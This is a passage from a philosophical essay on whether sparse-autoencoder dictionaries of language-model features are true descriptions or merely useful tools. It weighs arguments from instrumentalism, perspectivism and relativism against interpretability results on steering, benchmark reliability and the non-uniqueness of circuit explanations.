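The check on L0 is also neutral about width, since it only compares dictionaries of the same width. It assumes that features correspond to directions nearly at right angles, which a sceptic about features could reject. Dorrell's conditions assume even less, because they follow from the loss alone. Real dictionaries satisfied these conditions on their training data but increasingly violated them on other kinds of data. A dictionary may therefore be sound for one kind of text and not for another, and anyone who bases a claim on it should specify which kind the claim covers.

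Permissiveness is therefore false, and showing this does not require a preferred width. The tests do not single out one width either, so non-uniqueness is the only one of the three claims that an argument for collapse can use as a premise. Because the tests rule out some dictionaries regardless of purpose, instrumentalists have to show that purposes alone decide among those that pass. Relativists need two dictionaries that both pass and still support incompatible claims, because a conflict with a dictionary whose L0 is far too low shows only that the dictionary is wrong.

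## The argument that only usefulness is left

An instrumentalist can agree that some dictionaries are defective and still hold that all that matters about the sound ones is what each is good for. Margaret Morrison made the best argument for this view in 2011, based on models of the atomic nucleus.

### Incompatible models of the nucleus

Physicists have more than two dozen models of the nucleus, and most of them are incompatible with one another. Massimi (2018) discusses four in *Perspectival modeling*. In the liquid drop model, the nucleus is a drop of incompressible fluid. In the shell model, protons and neutrons sit in concentric shells governed by "magic numbers" such as 2, 8, 20 and 28. In the cluster model, they form small groups inside the nucleus. In the quark model, the nucleus is a collection of strongly interacting quarks.

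The models suit different experiments. According to *Models of the Nucleus*, the liquid drop model explains fission and scattering, while the shell model explains nuclear decay and what happens when a single proton or neutron gains energy. But success and truth do not go together here. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as an object of classical physics, and physicists know that it is a quantum object. The shell model is right about that and yet does not always predict well. From the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Morrison's argument, one can extract these steps:

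1. The nucleus has a definite structure and dynamics, whichever model physicists use.
2. The models ascribe incompatible structures to it.
3. Each model succeeds with only some of the experimental evidence, and each has internal problems.
4. Success of this limited kind, spread over incompatible models, does not justify belief in any of the structures.
5. So physicists can rate each model by its predictions, but they cannot read any of them as a true description.
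6. To rate models by their predictions without reading them as true is instrumentalism. Perspectivists who accept all the models are therefore instrumentalists.

Morrison concluded that perspectivism is "simply a re-branded version of instrumentalism". Morrison had already leaned toward instrumentalism about models in the mid-1990s, describing them as "instruments" with which people intervene in the world and warning against treating them as hypotheses about how the world is constructed. Some physicists have taken a similar attitude. In *Nuclear models*, Inglis (1969) called each model a simplification that can be useful in appropriate circumstances.

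The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the first step begs the question against Giere, the argument's main target. He would probably deny that anyone can speak of the nucleus's structure apart from every model. Perspectival realists about features cannot use this defence, because their independence thesis is the first step applied to features instead of structure.

The fourth step is easier to resist. The liquid drop model's success with fission could be a reason to believe part of the model, though it is no reason to think that the nucleus is a fluid. Massimi describes a realist who takes the model to be approximately true about how fission releases binding energy, the energy that holds the nucleus together, and wrong about the fluid. The fifth step follows only if success doesn't support even a partial claim like this. The argument is therefore strong against belief in whole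 models but much weaker against belief in parts of them. It also applies to ordinary realists, who infer truth from success too, so perspectival realists would not be the only ones who need to answer it.

### The argument applied to dictionaries

A version for dictionaries might run as follows:

1. Which features a network has does not depend on anyone's dictionary.
2. Read literally, dictionaries of different widths list different features for the same activations.
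3. No width is best for every task, and researchers sensibly choose a dictionary to suit the task.
4. Success at a task does not justify belief in a dictionary's list, because dictionaries with other lists succeed at other tasks.
5. So researchers who accept several dictionaries are entitled to believe only that each is useful for something, and the truth thesis adds nothing to this.

The third step is the practical advice of Leask and colleagues to try several widths. Williams and colleagues propose a similar but more general standard, which is support for "causal understanding, prediction, and intervention". On the face of it, an instrumentalist could accept this as written.

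But the phrase "causal understanding" is awkward for an instrumentalist. Williams and colleagues take it from philosophical work on mechanisms, which explains something by identifying the parts and activities that produce it. They note that philosophers contrast such explanations with merely descriptive models, which fit the data without capturing the causes. A barometer helps predict storms, but holding its needle still doesn't prevent them. If a latent is related to Arabic text in the same way, it predicts Arabic but gives no causal understanding of how the network handles it. So a decomposition can fully meet the standard only if some causal claims based on it are true. This is a much weaker requirement than mirroring a unique real structure.

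The fourth step has the same gap as Morrison's. Even if no task gives a reason to believe that the network has exactly three base64 features, some task may still give a reason to believe that it treats digits and letters differently. Instrumentalists therefore have to argue that even modest claims like the second add nothing to usefulness.

### How useful dictionaries are

Both sides take for granted that dictionaries succeed at something. One test of this is steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes so that a chosen concept appears in the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared several ways of doing this in two versions of Gemma 2, at two layers in each. For each layer they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of latents. A language model then graded every steered response 0, 1 or 2 on three counts: how well it incorporated the concept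 ($c$), how well it followed the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean of the grades:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

This average penalizes failure on any one count. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores 0.

Prompting, where one tells the model to include the concept, worked best, followed by finetuning, which is further training of the model. Dictionaries were not competitive at this or at detection, where the task is to recognise texts that contain the concept. One of the best detection methods subtracted the average activations for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, and needed only 144 labelled examples per concept. The concepts came from descriptions of the dictionaries' own latents, so if anything the comparison should have favoured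 dictionaries.

Part of the problem was the descriptions of the latents. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead labelled latents by matching them with the tags people put on posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. With these labels, steering by latents came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a form of finetuning that needs little compute. The gap between latents and prompting mostly closed on the grade for incorporating the concept, but prompting still had the better overall score.

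Other methods can also outperform dictionaries at classification. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes a study in which Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers trained on latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression. This held when data were scarce, when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data. A Google DeepMind team found a similar result on a safety-related task.

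Chanin asked whether the usual tests can tell good dictionaries from bad ones. He audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard suite. To measure their noise, he scored one dictionary five times with different random seeds. Sparse probing, which predicts a concept from a handful of latents, was very steady in the version with the most datasets. With five latents, its average accuracy was 0.800, and a difference between two dictionaries had to exceed only 0.008 to be reliable. Targeted probe perturbation was far noisier. It deletes the latents that matter most for one category and checks whether classifiers for other categories still work. With 50 latents deleted, the average score was 0.094 and the smallest reliable difference was 0.083.

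Chanin also trained four very different dictionaries and four that differed in one setting. The measures ranked the first group in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but their rankings of the second group were barely correlated, at 0.08. On several measures, a different dictionary ranked highest in each of three training runs. There may therefore be no stable answer to which of several similar dictionaries is most useful.

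Poor scores are a problem for instrumentalists. If usefulness is a dictionary's only merit and a prompt does the job better, there is little reason to keep the dictionary for that job. A realist can reply that models learn to follow prompts in training, whether or not anyone has described their activations correctly. Similarly, a correct account of how a car engine burns fuel is not much help in steering the car. But realists usually infer truth from success, so poor scores leave them with less evidence that the dictionary is correct.

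Instrumentalists need only good scores, but realists also need false dictionaries to score worse. Chanin tested this with artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 dictionaries with 4,096 latents each, paired their latents with the known features, and used the average cosine similarity of the pairs to measure correctness. Sparse probing did reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between accuracy and correctness on one group of tasks. Another measure, spurious correlation removal, did badly. It starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, for example, all the doctors are men, and deletes latents to remove the bias. Its correlation with correctness was 0.65 when 10 latents were deleted but −0.64 when 500 were, so in the second case the more correct dictionaries tended to score lower. High scores are therefore modest evidence of truth on some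 tests and no evidence on others.

### Interventions that played no part in the choice

Suppose a researcher picks a dictionary because one of its latents sorts favourable film reviews from hostile ones well. An instrumentalist concludes only that the dictionary is good for sorting reviews. Someone who thinks the latent captures a feature the network uses will expect more, for example that raising the latent's strength makes the model write more favourably. The researcher did not consider this prediction when choosing the dictionary, so it is a fair test of the belief that the network uses the feature.

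Jørgensen and Hansen came close to running such a test. For each latent, they computed the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and used a high share to predict that the post would have a certain tag. They kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag. They then fixed the latent's strength at a high value while the model answered unrelated instructions, and checked whether the tag's topic appeared. Their full procedure also filtered the latents by a score that estimates how well each one steers. When they removed this filter and chose latents only by their correlation with the tags, steering got only modestly worse. This surprised them, because a correlation does not generally guarantee a causal effect.

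The test is only partly independent of the tuning. They tuned some of the procedure's settings using steering results, although they excluded one of the two layers and four of the eleven Stack Exchange forums. They also picked the best steering strength for each latent separately, then scored it on other responses. A comparison with random directions matched to the same tags would make the result more convincing.

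An intervention is a weaker test of latents when it is also used to choose them. In the experiment where Korznikov and colleagues made a model place Paris in Japan, the procedure learned which latents to transfer from "Tokyo" by training on that same task. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, it had a lot of room to fit the task, which may be one reason partly random dictionaries did so well. At one setting they scored 0.78, higher than ordinary dictionaries did.

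Predictions about new interventions are the best candidate for something that realism adds. Instrumentalists can accept, as a rule of thumb, that steering with a well-labeled latent usually has the effect its label suggests. But accepting this means believing a causal claim about the network, one that holds whatever the researcher's purposes are. They can still refuse to believe that a feature is responsible for the effect.

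### Why a dictionary works

A feature would explain why one latent succeeds at two tasks. If the network uses a certain direction to represent baseball, we would expect the latent with that direction to be active on posts about baseball, and we would expect strengthening it to make the model bring up baseball. Without the feature, it would be a coincidence that the same latent does both.

An explanation in terms of features is worth giving only if no simpler one works as well. Luck is probably enough to explain why single latents with fixed random directions sometimes predicted concepts as well as trained ones did. Successful steering with latents chosen in advance is harder to explain by luck, so there is more reason to explain it in terms of features.

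Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways in which an explanation can fit a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is also explanatorily faithful to the extent that it goes through the same steps, meaning that the activations $s_i$ it implies at each layer $i$ closely match the network's own activations $x_i$. This second criterion rules out explanations that reach the right output through the wrong steps. A pure instrumentalist would have no reason to reject those explanations.

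However, this explanation does not favor one accurate dictionary over another. Any two dictionaries that rebuild activations accurately will match the network at that layer, however differently they divide the activations up. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a commentary by one of the makers of AxBench, notes that even perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity would not determine the latents. The usual penalty on the latents' total strength does not help much. A concept can have one latent with strength 5 or two latents in the same direction with strengths 2 and 3, with the same reconstruction and penalty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has a unique underlying explanation, but matching activations could not reveal which dictionary belongs to it. The explanation of a dictionary's success therefore supports the claim that the network uses a direction for baseball,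 but it gives much less support to any particular list of features.

### Dictionaries that are useful and false

A dictionary can be useful and false, so being right can't consist in being useful. In one of many examples from artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common. One standard design explained about 67% of the variance, which would normally pass for a fairly good result, but only three of the features matched a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Another design recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible.

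Chanin found the same gap in a test of usefulness. In almost all of his 35 dictionaries, 16 latents were enough to predict correctly, more than 99% of the time, whether a given feature was present, yet the dictionaries' correctness ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. He also built a perfect dictionary, containing the exact directions and strengths of the 4,096 most common features. It ranked below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries on spurious correlation removal at the recommended setting. So a true dictionary can also be less useful than a false one.

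Instrumentalists can object that these cases prove less than they seem to, because the researchers listed the features before making the data, whereas nobody specified Gemma's features in advance. Calling a dictionary of Gemma false assumes that Gemma has a true list of features, which instrumentalists doubt. They are right that the artificial cases do not establish that real networks have features. But the cases do show that "useful" and "true" have different meanings, and that a dictionary can score well without being true. They support the independence thesis as a coherent idea, but the truth thesis still needs evidence.

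A more accommodating instrumentalist might say that a false dictionary is one that will fail at some other task. False dictionaries often do fail this way. The one that found three features out of 3,200 would be a poor guide to almost any of the others. But no benchmark covers every possible task. An instrumentalist who calls a dictionary false because it would fail at tasks nobody has set is no longer judging it by its usefulness for present purposes, and has conceded most of what a realist wants.

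### Models as explorations of what is possible

Massimi shares some of Morrison's worries but thinks her argument depends on too demanding a view of models. On that view, a true model matches essential properties of its target, element by element. The liquid drop and shell models would then contradict each other, since the nucleus cannot essentially be both. Massimi replies that matching is not what makes something a scientific model. A toy Forth Bridge and a picture of the bridge on a stamp both match the real bridge part by part, but neither is a scientific model.

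She proposes that some models are about possibilities. Physicists looking for unknown particles use many models of what might exist, then rule most of them out by experiment. Ruling out all of them would still be progress. Incompatible models can therefore serve a realist's aims without each being a true description of what exists.

Dictionaries partly fit this account, because before anyone has intervened, a latent for base64 digits is a proposal about what the network might represent. Dictionaries of different widths give different proposals, and some of these fail, like the cluster of rarely active latents that Bricken and colleagues attribute to training. But the fit is poor in another respect, because Massimi separates her exploratory models from models of data that researchers already have, and a dictionary is trained to reconstruct such data.

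More seriously, an instrumentalist can welcome a tool that suggests hypotheses. If Mendeleev did dream of the periodic table, the dream was useful without being knowledge of chemistry. The knowledge comes from testing the hypotheses, so on this account the plurality thesis should be reworded to say that several dictionaries can each suggest what a network may represent, and that interventions then establish which suggestions are right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes it as unclear how a model that does not match its target can be about that target. This is less of a puzzle for dictionaries, because each latent comes with a direction, and researchers can change the activations along it and observe the effect.

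*Models of the Nucleus* offers a different solution, which does not require models to be about possibilities. The liquid drop and shell models are incompatible as descriptions of things, such as the constituents of the nucleus, but compatible as descriptions of processes. A similar distinction would suit the modest version of the truth thesis. "After a base64 digit, the network gives less support to another digit" describes a process and can be true however many base64 features there are.

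### Knowledge by interaction

Mazviita Chirimuuta has argued that the visual metaphor misleads both perspectivists and their critics. Calling knowledge perspectival can mean that it is partial, that it depends on someone's interests, or that it results from an interaction with the world. In Chirimuuta's view, Morrison considers only the first two. If models are supposed to mirror their targets, a model that fails to do so seems to be a mere instrument. Touch is a better comparison than sight, because we learn an object's shape by pressing on it, and the pressing changes the object. A model that results from this kind of interaction is more than an instrument, even though it doesn't mirror its target.

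The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two worries about this. The first is that some sciences, including parts of astronomy, seem to involve no such interaction. The second is that it is unclear whether a view that changes the meaning of realism so much should keep the name. The first worry applies to training a dictionary, which is like astronomy in that it uses recorded activations and leaves the network unchanged. Removing or strengthening a latent is closer to interaction, and this kind of work provides the best evidence that latents correspond to anything.

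Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a kind of "controlled damage", and *Methodological disaster zone* points out that an edited activation can be unlike any that an ordinary input would produce. If the network then does something new, it is unclear whether the intervention revealed a feature or created one. The commentary compares this to a person who could sing beautiful arias only under impossible cosmic circumstances. The ability might be real in some sense without explaining anything the person ever does. Interventions are therefore more informative about a network's normal workings when the change is small, or when it swaps in an activation that the network produced on another input. With that restriction, Chirimuuta's point about interaction gives perspectival realists a reason to count the results of interventions as knowledge of the network and not just as successful uses of a dictionary.

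### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett's 1991 paper "Real Patterns" suggests the reply that usefulness of the right kind is a sign of reality. Dennett held that a pattern exists in some data if there is a more efficient way to describe the data than to list them item by item. Suppose a string of 1,000 zeros and ones alternates perfectly except in ten places. Listing the string takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and the ten exceptions takes little more than 100, since each position needs about ten bits. Dennett thought that two people could describe different patterns in the same data, one accepting more exceptions in return for a simpler rule, and that no deeper fact need make one of them right.

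This account seems to fit dictionaries well. A narrow dictionary gives a shorter, simpler description than a wide one, but with larger errors. Both could pick out real patterns in the same activations. The account also differs from instrumentalism, because whether a description is shorter than a list does not depend on what anyone wants it for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect structure with compression, but add that a compressed computer file does not necessarily give anyone more understanding than the original.

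However, patterns are too easy to find. By Dennett's standard, even the "papers" latent of a random network picks out a real pattern, though not one that the network learned. *Methodological disaster zone* makes a related point about directions that researchers find by searching for ones that work in interventions. Such structure can be mathematically real, and the disagreement is over whether it matters. Dennett's reply therefore shows that there are truths about activations, but a truth about features requires evidence that the network uses the pattern. Perspectival realists have to go back to interventions to get that evidence.

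### Whether features are unobservable

Bas van Fraassen, an influential critic of scientific realism, distinguished what people can observe from what they cannot. On his view, someone who accepts a theory of electrons needs to believe only what it implies about observable things. If features were unobservable in the way electrons are, the same reasoning might settle the dispute in favour of the instrumentalists.

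Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, as unseen things that researchers posit to explain what they see. But they also stress how little of a network is hidden. Researchers know every weight, can record every activation exactly, and can repeat any experiment, whereas physicists have no comparable access to an electron. If a feature corresponds to a direction, anyone who has the direction can compute how far each activation extends along it.

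Van Fraassen meant observable by the unaided senses, so on a strict reading the numbers in a computer's memory are unobservable too. One could not then even believe that an activation contains a particular number, which is far more doubt than anyone in this dispute wants. On a looser reading, whatever researchers can measure exactly is observable. Activations, latents and the results of interventions are then all observable, but researchers can still disagree about which description of these fully known numbers captures what the network represents. Two researchers could share a complete record of the activations for base64 text, and one could still say that the network has a single base64 feature while the other says that it has three.

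## The argument that incompatible claims would all be true

The two researchers' counts seem to contradict each other. An instrumentalist can accept this, since neither count has to be true. Perspectival realists face a harder problem if they say that both researchers have knowledge of the network, because people can know only what is true. Chakravartty (2010) turned this kind of worry into a general argument that perspectivism leads to relativism in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*.

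### Knowledge of perspectival facts only

Chakravartty uses "fact" to mean a true proposition. A non-perspectival fact is true whichever perspective one takes, while a perspectival fact is true only from, or relative to, some perspective. Most talk of perspectives is harmless because it requires only non-perspectival facts. For example, Greenland looks about as large as Africa on a Mercator map and far smaller on a Peters map, but it has only one area. That area and the geometry of the two projections explain how Greenland looks on both maps.

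Perspectivism becomes controversial when someone adds that perspectival facts are all that anyone can know. Chakravartty distinguishes two reasons for saying so:

- P1: We know only perspectival facts, because non-perspectival facts are beyond our reach.
- P2: We know only perspectival facts, because there are no non-perspectival facts.

If P1 held for maps, Greenland would have an area that nobody could know. If P2 held, it would have an area only relative to a particular map. Like P1, P2 makes non-perspectival knowledge impossible, but P1 could be true even if P2 were false.

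Under P1, two scientists with different models can each know something that is true relative to their own model, but neither can find out how things are apart from the models. Chakravartty calls this conceptual relativism. Under P2, this relativism goes deeper, because the world itself has no features apart from perspectives. Chakravartty doubts that P2 is coherent. Physicists treat water as a continuous medium to study how it flows and as a collection of particles to study how a chemical spreads through it. If both models were true and there were nothing more to water than the models, water would have to be both a continuous medium and a collection of particles.

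Giere's remark that truth claims are always relative to a perspective invites the charge of relativism because it is about truth. A realist can easily accept his other claim, that knowledge always comes from some perspective, just as one can accept that every survey of Greenland started from somewhere. Potters spells out the problem with the remark about truth in *Perspectivism and the epistemology of experimentation*. If truth is relative to perspectives, and science keeps producing different perspectives on the same thing, then scientists end up with incompatible truths and no way to reduce them to a common one.

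Giere may have meant something weaker. Chakravartty reports that Giere, in correspondence, preferred something like P1 to P2, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that perspectival facts play no part in his original view. Massimi avoids the problem by making only justification perspectival. In an example Potters takes from her work, the physicist J. J. Thomson believed that electrons were structures in the ether, which was false but justified from his perspective, given what he knew. Similarly, a researcher with only a narrow dictionary might have good reason to believe that a network has a single base64 feature, and be wrong.

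Perspectival realists about features have to reject both P1 and P2, since their truth thesis rules out the first and their independence thesis the second. To show that they are relativists all the same, a critic needs an argument like this one:

1. Two dictionaries of different widths both pass the tests that assume no preferred width.
2. Researchers gain knowledge of the network's features from both.
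3. Whatever they know is true.
4. Some of what they know from one dictionary contradicts some of what they know from the other.
5. So contradictory claims about the network's features are both true.
6. This is possible only if each claim is true relative to its own dictionary, and then the independence thesis is false.

The second step is the plurality thesis, and the third follows from the meaning of "know". Perspectival realists can resist the argument at the fourth step, but they have to show that researchers never know both of two claims that really contradict each other.

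### What a contradiction would require

Two claims contradict each other only if one denies what the other affirms about the same network, layer and inputs, using the words in the same sense. In many apparent conflicts between dictionaries, one dictionary leaves out something the other includes, without denying it. The narrow GPT-2 dictionary of Leask and colleagues has no latent for "make sure", but that doesn't imply that GPT-2 lacks such a feature. A contradiction arises only if someone adds the claim that the narrow dictionary lists every feature, and the evidence on width gives no reason to believe that claim.

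Other conflicts come from different uses of the word "feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that interpretability researchers use it for individual neurons, directions, entries in a dictionary and the nodes of a circuit (a part of a network that carries out some task). Two people who use the word in different senses can count different numbers of features in a network while agreeing about everything in it.

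Adding "according to this dictionary" to each claim would also remove every contradiction, but the truth thesis is about networks, so perspectival realists need claims without the prefix. "According to the narrow dictionary there is one base64 feature" is compatible with "according to the wide dictionary there are three", but both could be true whatever the network is like. In the same way, "According to Ptolemy, the sun goes round the earth" is true and gives no information about the sun.

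Claims about which latent is active are the easiest to deal with, because each describes the output of a particular encoder. If the narrow dictionary's base64 latent is active on some token and none of the wide dictionary's base64 latents are, a conflict arises only if one researcher infers that the network registers the token as base64 and another infers that it does not. Then one of them has made an ordinary measurement error, perhaps because training set a latent's threshold too high to detect a weak signal.

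### Three objects or seven

Claims about the number of features look more promising for a relativist, and Hilary Putnam's counting case shows why. In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Putnam imagined a world with three individuals, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and asked how many objects it contains. One logician counts three. Another holds that any two or more individuals together make up a further object, and so counts seven: $a$, $b$, $c$, $a+b$, $a+c$, $b+c$ and $a+b+c$. With $n$ individuals, the second logician counts $2^n - 1$ objects.

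Putnam thought that neither count is the right one independently of a choice about how to use "object". Once someone has made that choice, the answer is not up to them, so the first logician would be wrong to say four. Putnam called this conceptual relativity and used it to argue against metaphysical realism.

The three individuals could be the latents for digits, letters and encoded ASCII in the dictionary with 4,096 entries. Counting only these latents gives three, and counting their combinations as well gives seven. The combination of all three is roughly what the single latent in the narrow dictionary responds to. So the researcher who says "one" has counted only that combination, while the researcher who says "three" has counted only the individual latents. Each could describe the other's features in their own vocabulary.

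John Searle objected that a case like Putnam's doesn't threaten realism. A person's weight is one number in pounds and another in kilograms, and nobody thinks this makes weight relative to a point of view. On this objection, the two logicians mean different things by "object", and they can accept each other's answers once they notice this. Gottlob Frege had made a related point in the nineteenth century, that a pile of playing cards has no number until one knows whether to count cards or packs.

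Other philosophers, including Peter van Inwagen and Theodore Sider, raise the opposite objection. They think both logicians can be using "there is" in the same sense, and that whether $a$ and $b$ make up a further thing is a real question in that sense. If so, at least one of the two counts is wrong, even if it is very hard to find out which.

Putnam anticipated a realist who says that the world is like dough and our concepts are like cookie cutters, so we choose the shapes but not the dough. He replied that there is no neutral way to say what the dough consists of, because any list of its parts already favours one of the logicians. This reply is weaker for neural networks, because all parties can describe the activations neutrally, as lists of numbers, without deciding what counts as a feature.

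A more important difference is that nothing in Putnam's world depends on whether $a+b$ exists. If a feature is a property that the network represents or uses, it matters whether base64 text in general is a feature. A later layer might respond to base64 text of any kind, or only to digits, letters and encoded ASCII separately, and researchers can intervene to find out. Bricken and colleagues' findings suggest a bit of both, since the letter and digit latents support mostly the same predictions, except about whether a digit comes next. Both "exactly one" and "exactly three" may therefore be wrong on this criterion.

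Counting therefore does not give relativists a case in which incompatible claims are both true in the same sense. If the two researchers use different criteria, their counts are compatible. If they use the same precise criterion, at most one count is true. The criterion might also be too vague to settle the matter, since a network can use a property slightly, but then neither count is definitely true.

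### Which units are basic

It is harder to tell whether claims about basic units conflict. One dictionary might have a latent for blue squares while another has separate latents for blue and for squares. If "basic" means only that a dictionary does not break the item down further, blue squares are basic in the first and not in the second, so the claims do not conflict. But a researcher who calls blue squares basic may mean that the network does not use blue separately from squares. That contradicts the claim that it does, and at most one of these claims can be true.

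A good reconstruction and a low loss don't show which dictionary is correct, because very different dictionaries can achieve both. For example, if a dictionary has one latent for speech and one for music, a different dictionary whose two latents are mixtures of speech and music can reconstruct the activations equally well.

Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers can accept this by comparing latents to coordinates. Cartesian and polar coordinates describe the same geometry, and neither is more fundamental. On this structuralist view, researchers can know the relations that every admissible set of coordinates preserves, but not a privileged set of underlying entities. If the comparison holds, there may be no answer to which units are basic, in which case two dictionaries with different units would not contradict each other.

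It may not hold completely, because later layers do not have to treat all coordinates alike. If a later layer responded to speech and ignored music, the speech direction would be a better unit than either mixture. Joshi and colleagues allow for this when they say that what researchers can identify depends on the interactions available to them. So a claim about basic units can be a real claim about the network, and two such claims can really conflict, but no one can know either from dictionaries alone. This is ignorance about one kind of question, as P1 holds, and it does not make both claims true.

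### Which feature caused an output

Suppose that after the digit 7 in a base64 string, a network predicts another base64 character, and gives letters a higher probability than digits. One researcher says that the base64 feature caused this prediction, and another says that the digit feature did. They may both be right. Chakravartty borrows an example about Willie Sutton, an American bank robber of the 1920s and 1930s. An unhappy childhood may explain why Sutton robbed banks rather than living honestly, but he robbed banks rather than shops because banks are where the money is. Similarly, the base64 feature may explain why the network predicts base64 rather than English, while the digit feature explains why it predicts a letter rather than another digit.

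Claims to have found *the* feature, or *the* circuit, responsible for an output are harder to reconcile. If changing some components changes the output, that shows the change was enough to have that effect, but not that nothing else would have done the same. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They say this may reflect the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

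*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how often claims of this kind are wrong. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their values with the values they had when the model answered the first step alone. In 28 of 32 combinations of model and question, the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar", or the equivalent for other questions. This never happened with 12 random neurons.

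Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test all of them. A few neurons were often enough to change the model's preferred answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed it. This happened more often when the model was unsure, in 13 of the 15 cases with a small margin between the two answers but only 4 of the 13 with a large one. Yavuz calls this pattern exploratory, having picked the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results.

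In those 17 cases, changing the neurons in either subset is enough to change the answer, and the claims that each subset is sufficient are compatible. The claims that only the first subset can change the answer and that only the second can are incompatible, but this does not help the relativist because both are false. Yavuz studied neurons rather than latents, but the same reasoning would apply if two sets of latents each had the effect.

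### Many explanations of one small network

The experiments considered so far do not rule out that better tests would single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for cases where strict tests fail to do so. They trained networks small enough that they could list a large share of the possible explanations and check each one.

The main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know whether the usual methods would show which procedure the network follows,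 and in which neurons.

They tried two strategies. In the first, they searched for circuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections that give the right answers when the rest of the network is removed. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logical operations, such as AND and OR, that fit the neurons' activity from layer to layer. In the second, they started with a candidate procedure and looked for groups of neurons that might carry out its steps. They tested each match by replacing a group's values with those it had on another input and checking whether the output changed as the procedure predicted. The proportion of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy, and they accepted only matches that scored 1.

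Two explanations counted as incompatible only if they concerned the same behaviour, came from the same strategy, and still described different procedures or placed the same procedure in different parts of the network. So differences in purpose cannot explain away the conflict between them.

Using the first strategy, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of 535.8 acceptable labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. For the second, they tried only two procedures and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

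As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. These are undercounts, because the search skipped the denser circuits. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after about four. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

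This is the hardest case for perspectival realists. If passing the tests were enough for knowledge, they would have to say that researchers know thousands of incompatible things about one tiny network, and the argument for relativism would succeed.

### Whether the rival explanations are all true

Some labels that seem to conflict are compatible. A neuron's label depends on the threshold above which it counts as "on". Suppose that a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are. With a threshold just above 0, the neuron looks like an OR gate, and with a threshold just above 1, it looks like an AND gate. Both labels correctly describe part of what the neuron does, which is to add its inputs. They conflict only if someone makes the false claim that the neuron computes OR and nothing else.

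*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also treats the same procedure in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network might contain the procedure twice. A later paper that shares authors with it, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, works through the simplest such case. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two neurons, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is. Removing either neuron by setting it to 0 leaves the output correct, so the circuits with only $A$, only $B$ and both all pass the standard test. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

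More interventions do help. If we set $A$ to 0 while $X$ is 1, the real network still gives 1, because $B$ is on, but the circuit with only $A$ gives 0. If we set $B$ to 0 instead, the network again gives 1, but the circuit with only $B$ gives 0. Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network every time. So "the network works through $A$ alone" and "the network works through $B$ alone" are both false, although both passed the first test.

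*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes from such cases that whether there is a unique best explanation depends on which questions one asks about the network, which kinds of explanation one allows and how one measures error. Different goals call for different choices, but once a researcher has made them, it is an objective matter which explanation does best. This isn't relativism, because the claim "This circuit answers these questions with the least error" is true or false for everyone, including people who would rather ask other questions.

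However, more interventions will not necessarily rule out all but one claim. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a procedure's steps can always be matched perfectly to a network's activity if the matching is complicated enough. Passing this kind of test therefore shows almost nothing unless the matching is restricted. Allowing only simple matches, such as directions, avoids the problem, but the conclusion then depends on assuming that the network represents things simply. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats a successful match as necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

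Méloux and colleagues discuss other responses to the problem. Preferring simpler explanations still left too many candidates in their experiments, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because a completely different one uses one fewer neuron. They suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify whatever it leaves out. They also consider accepting that there is no unique explanation, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They acknowledge that tiny networks may be unlike large ones, but think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at larger scales should show why.

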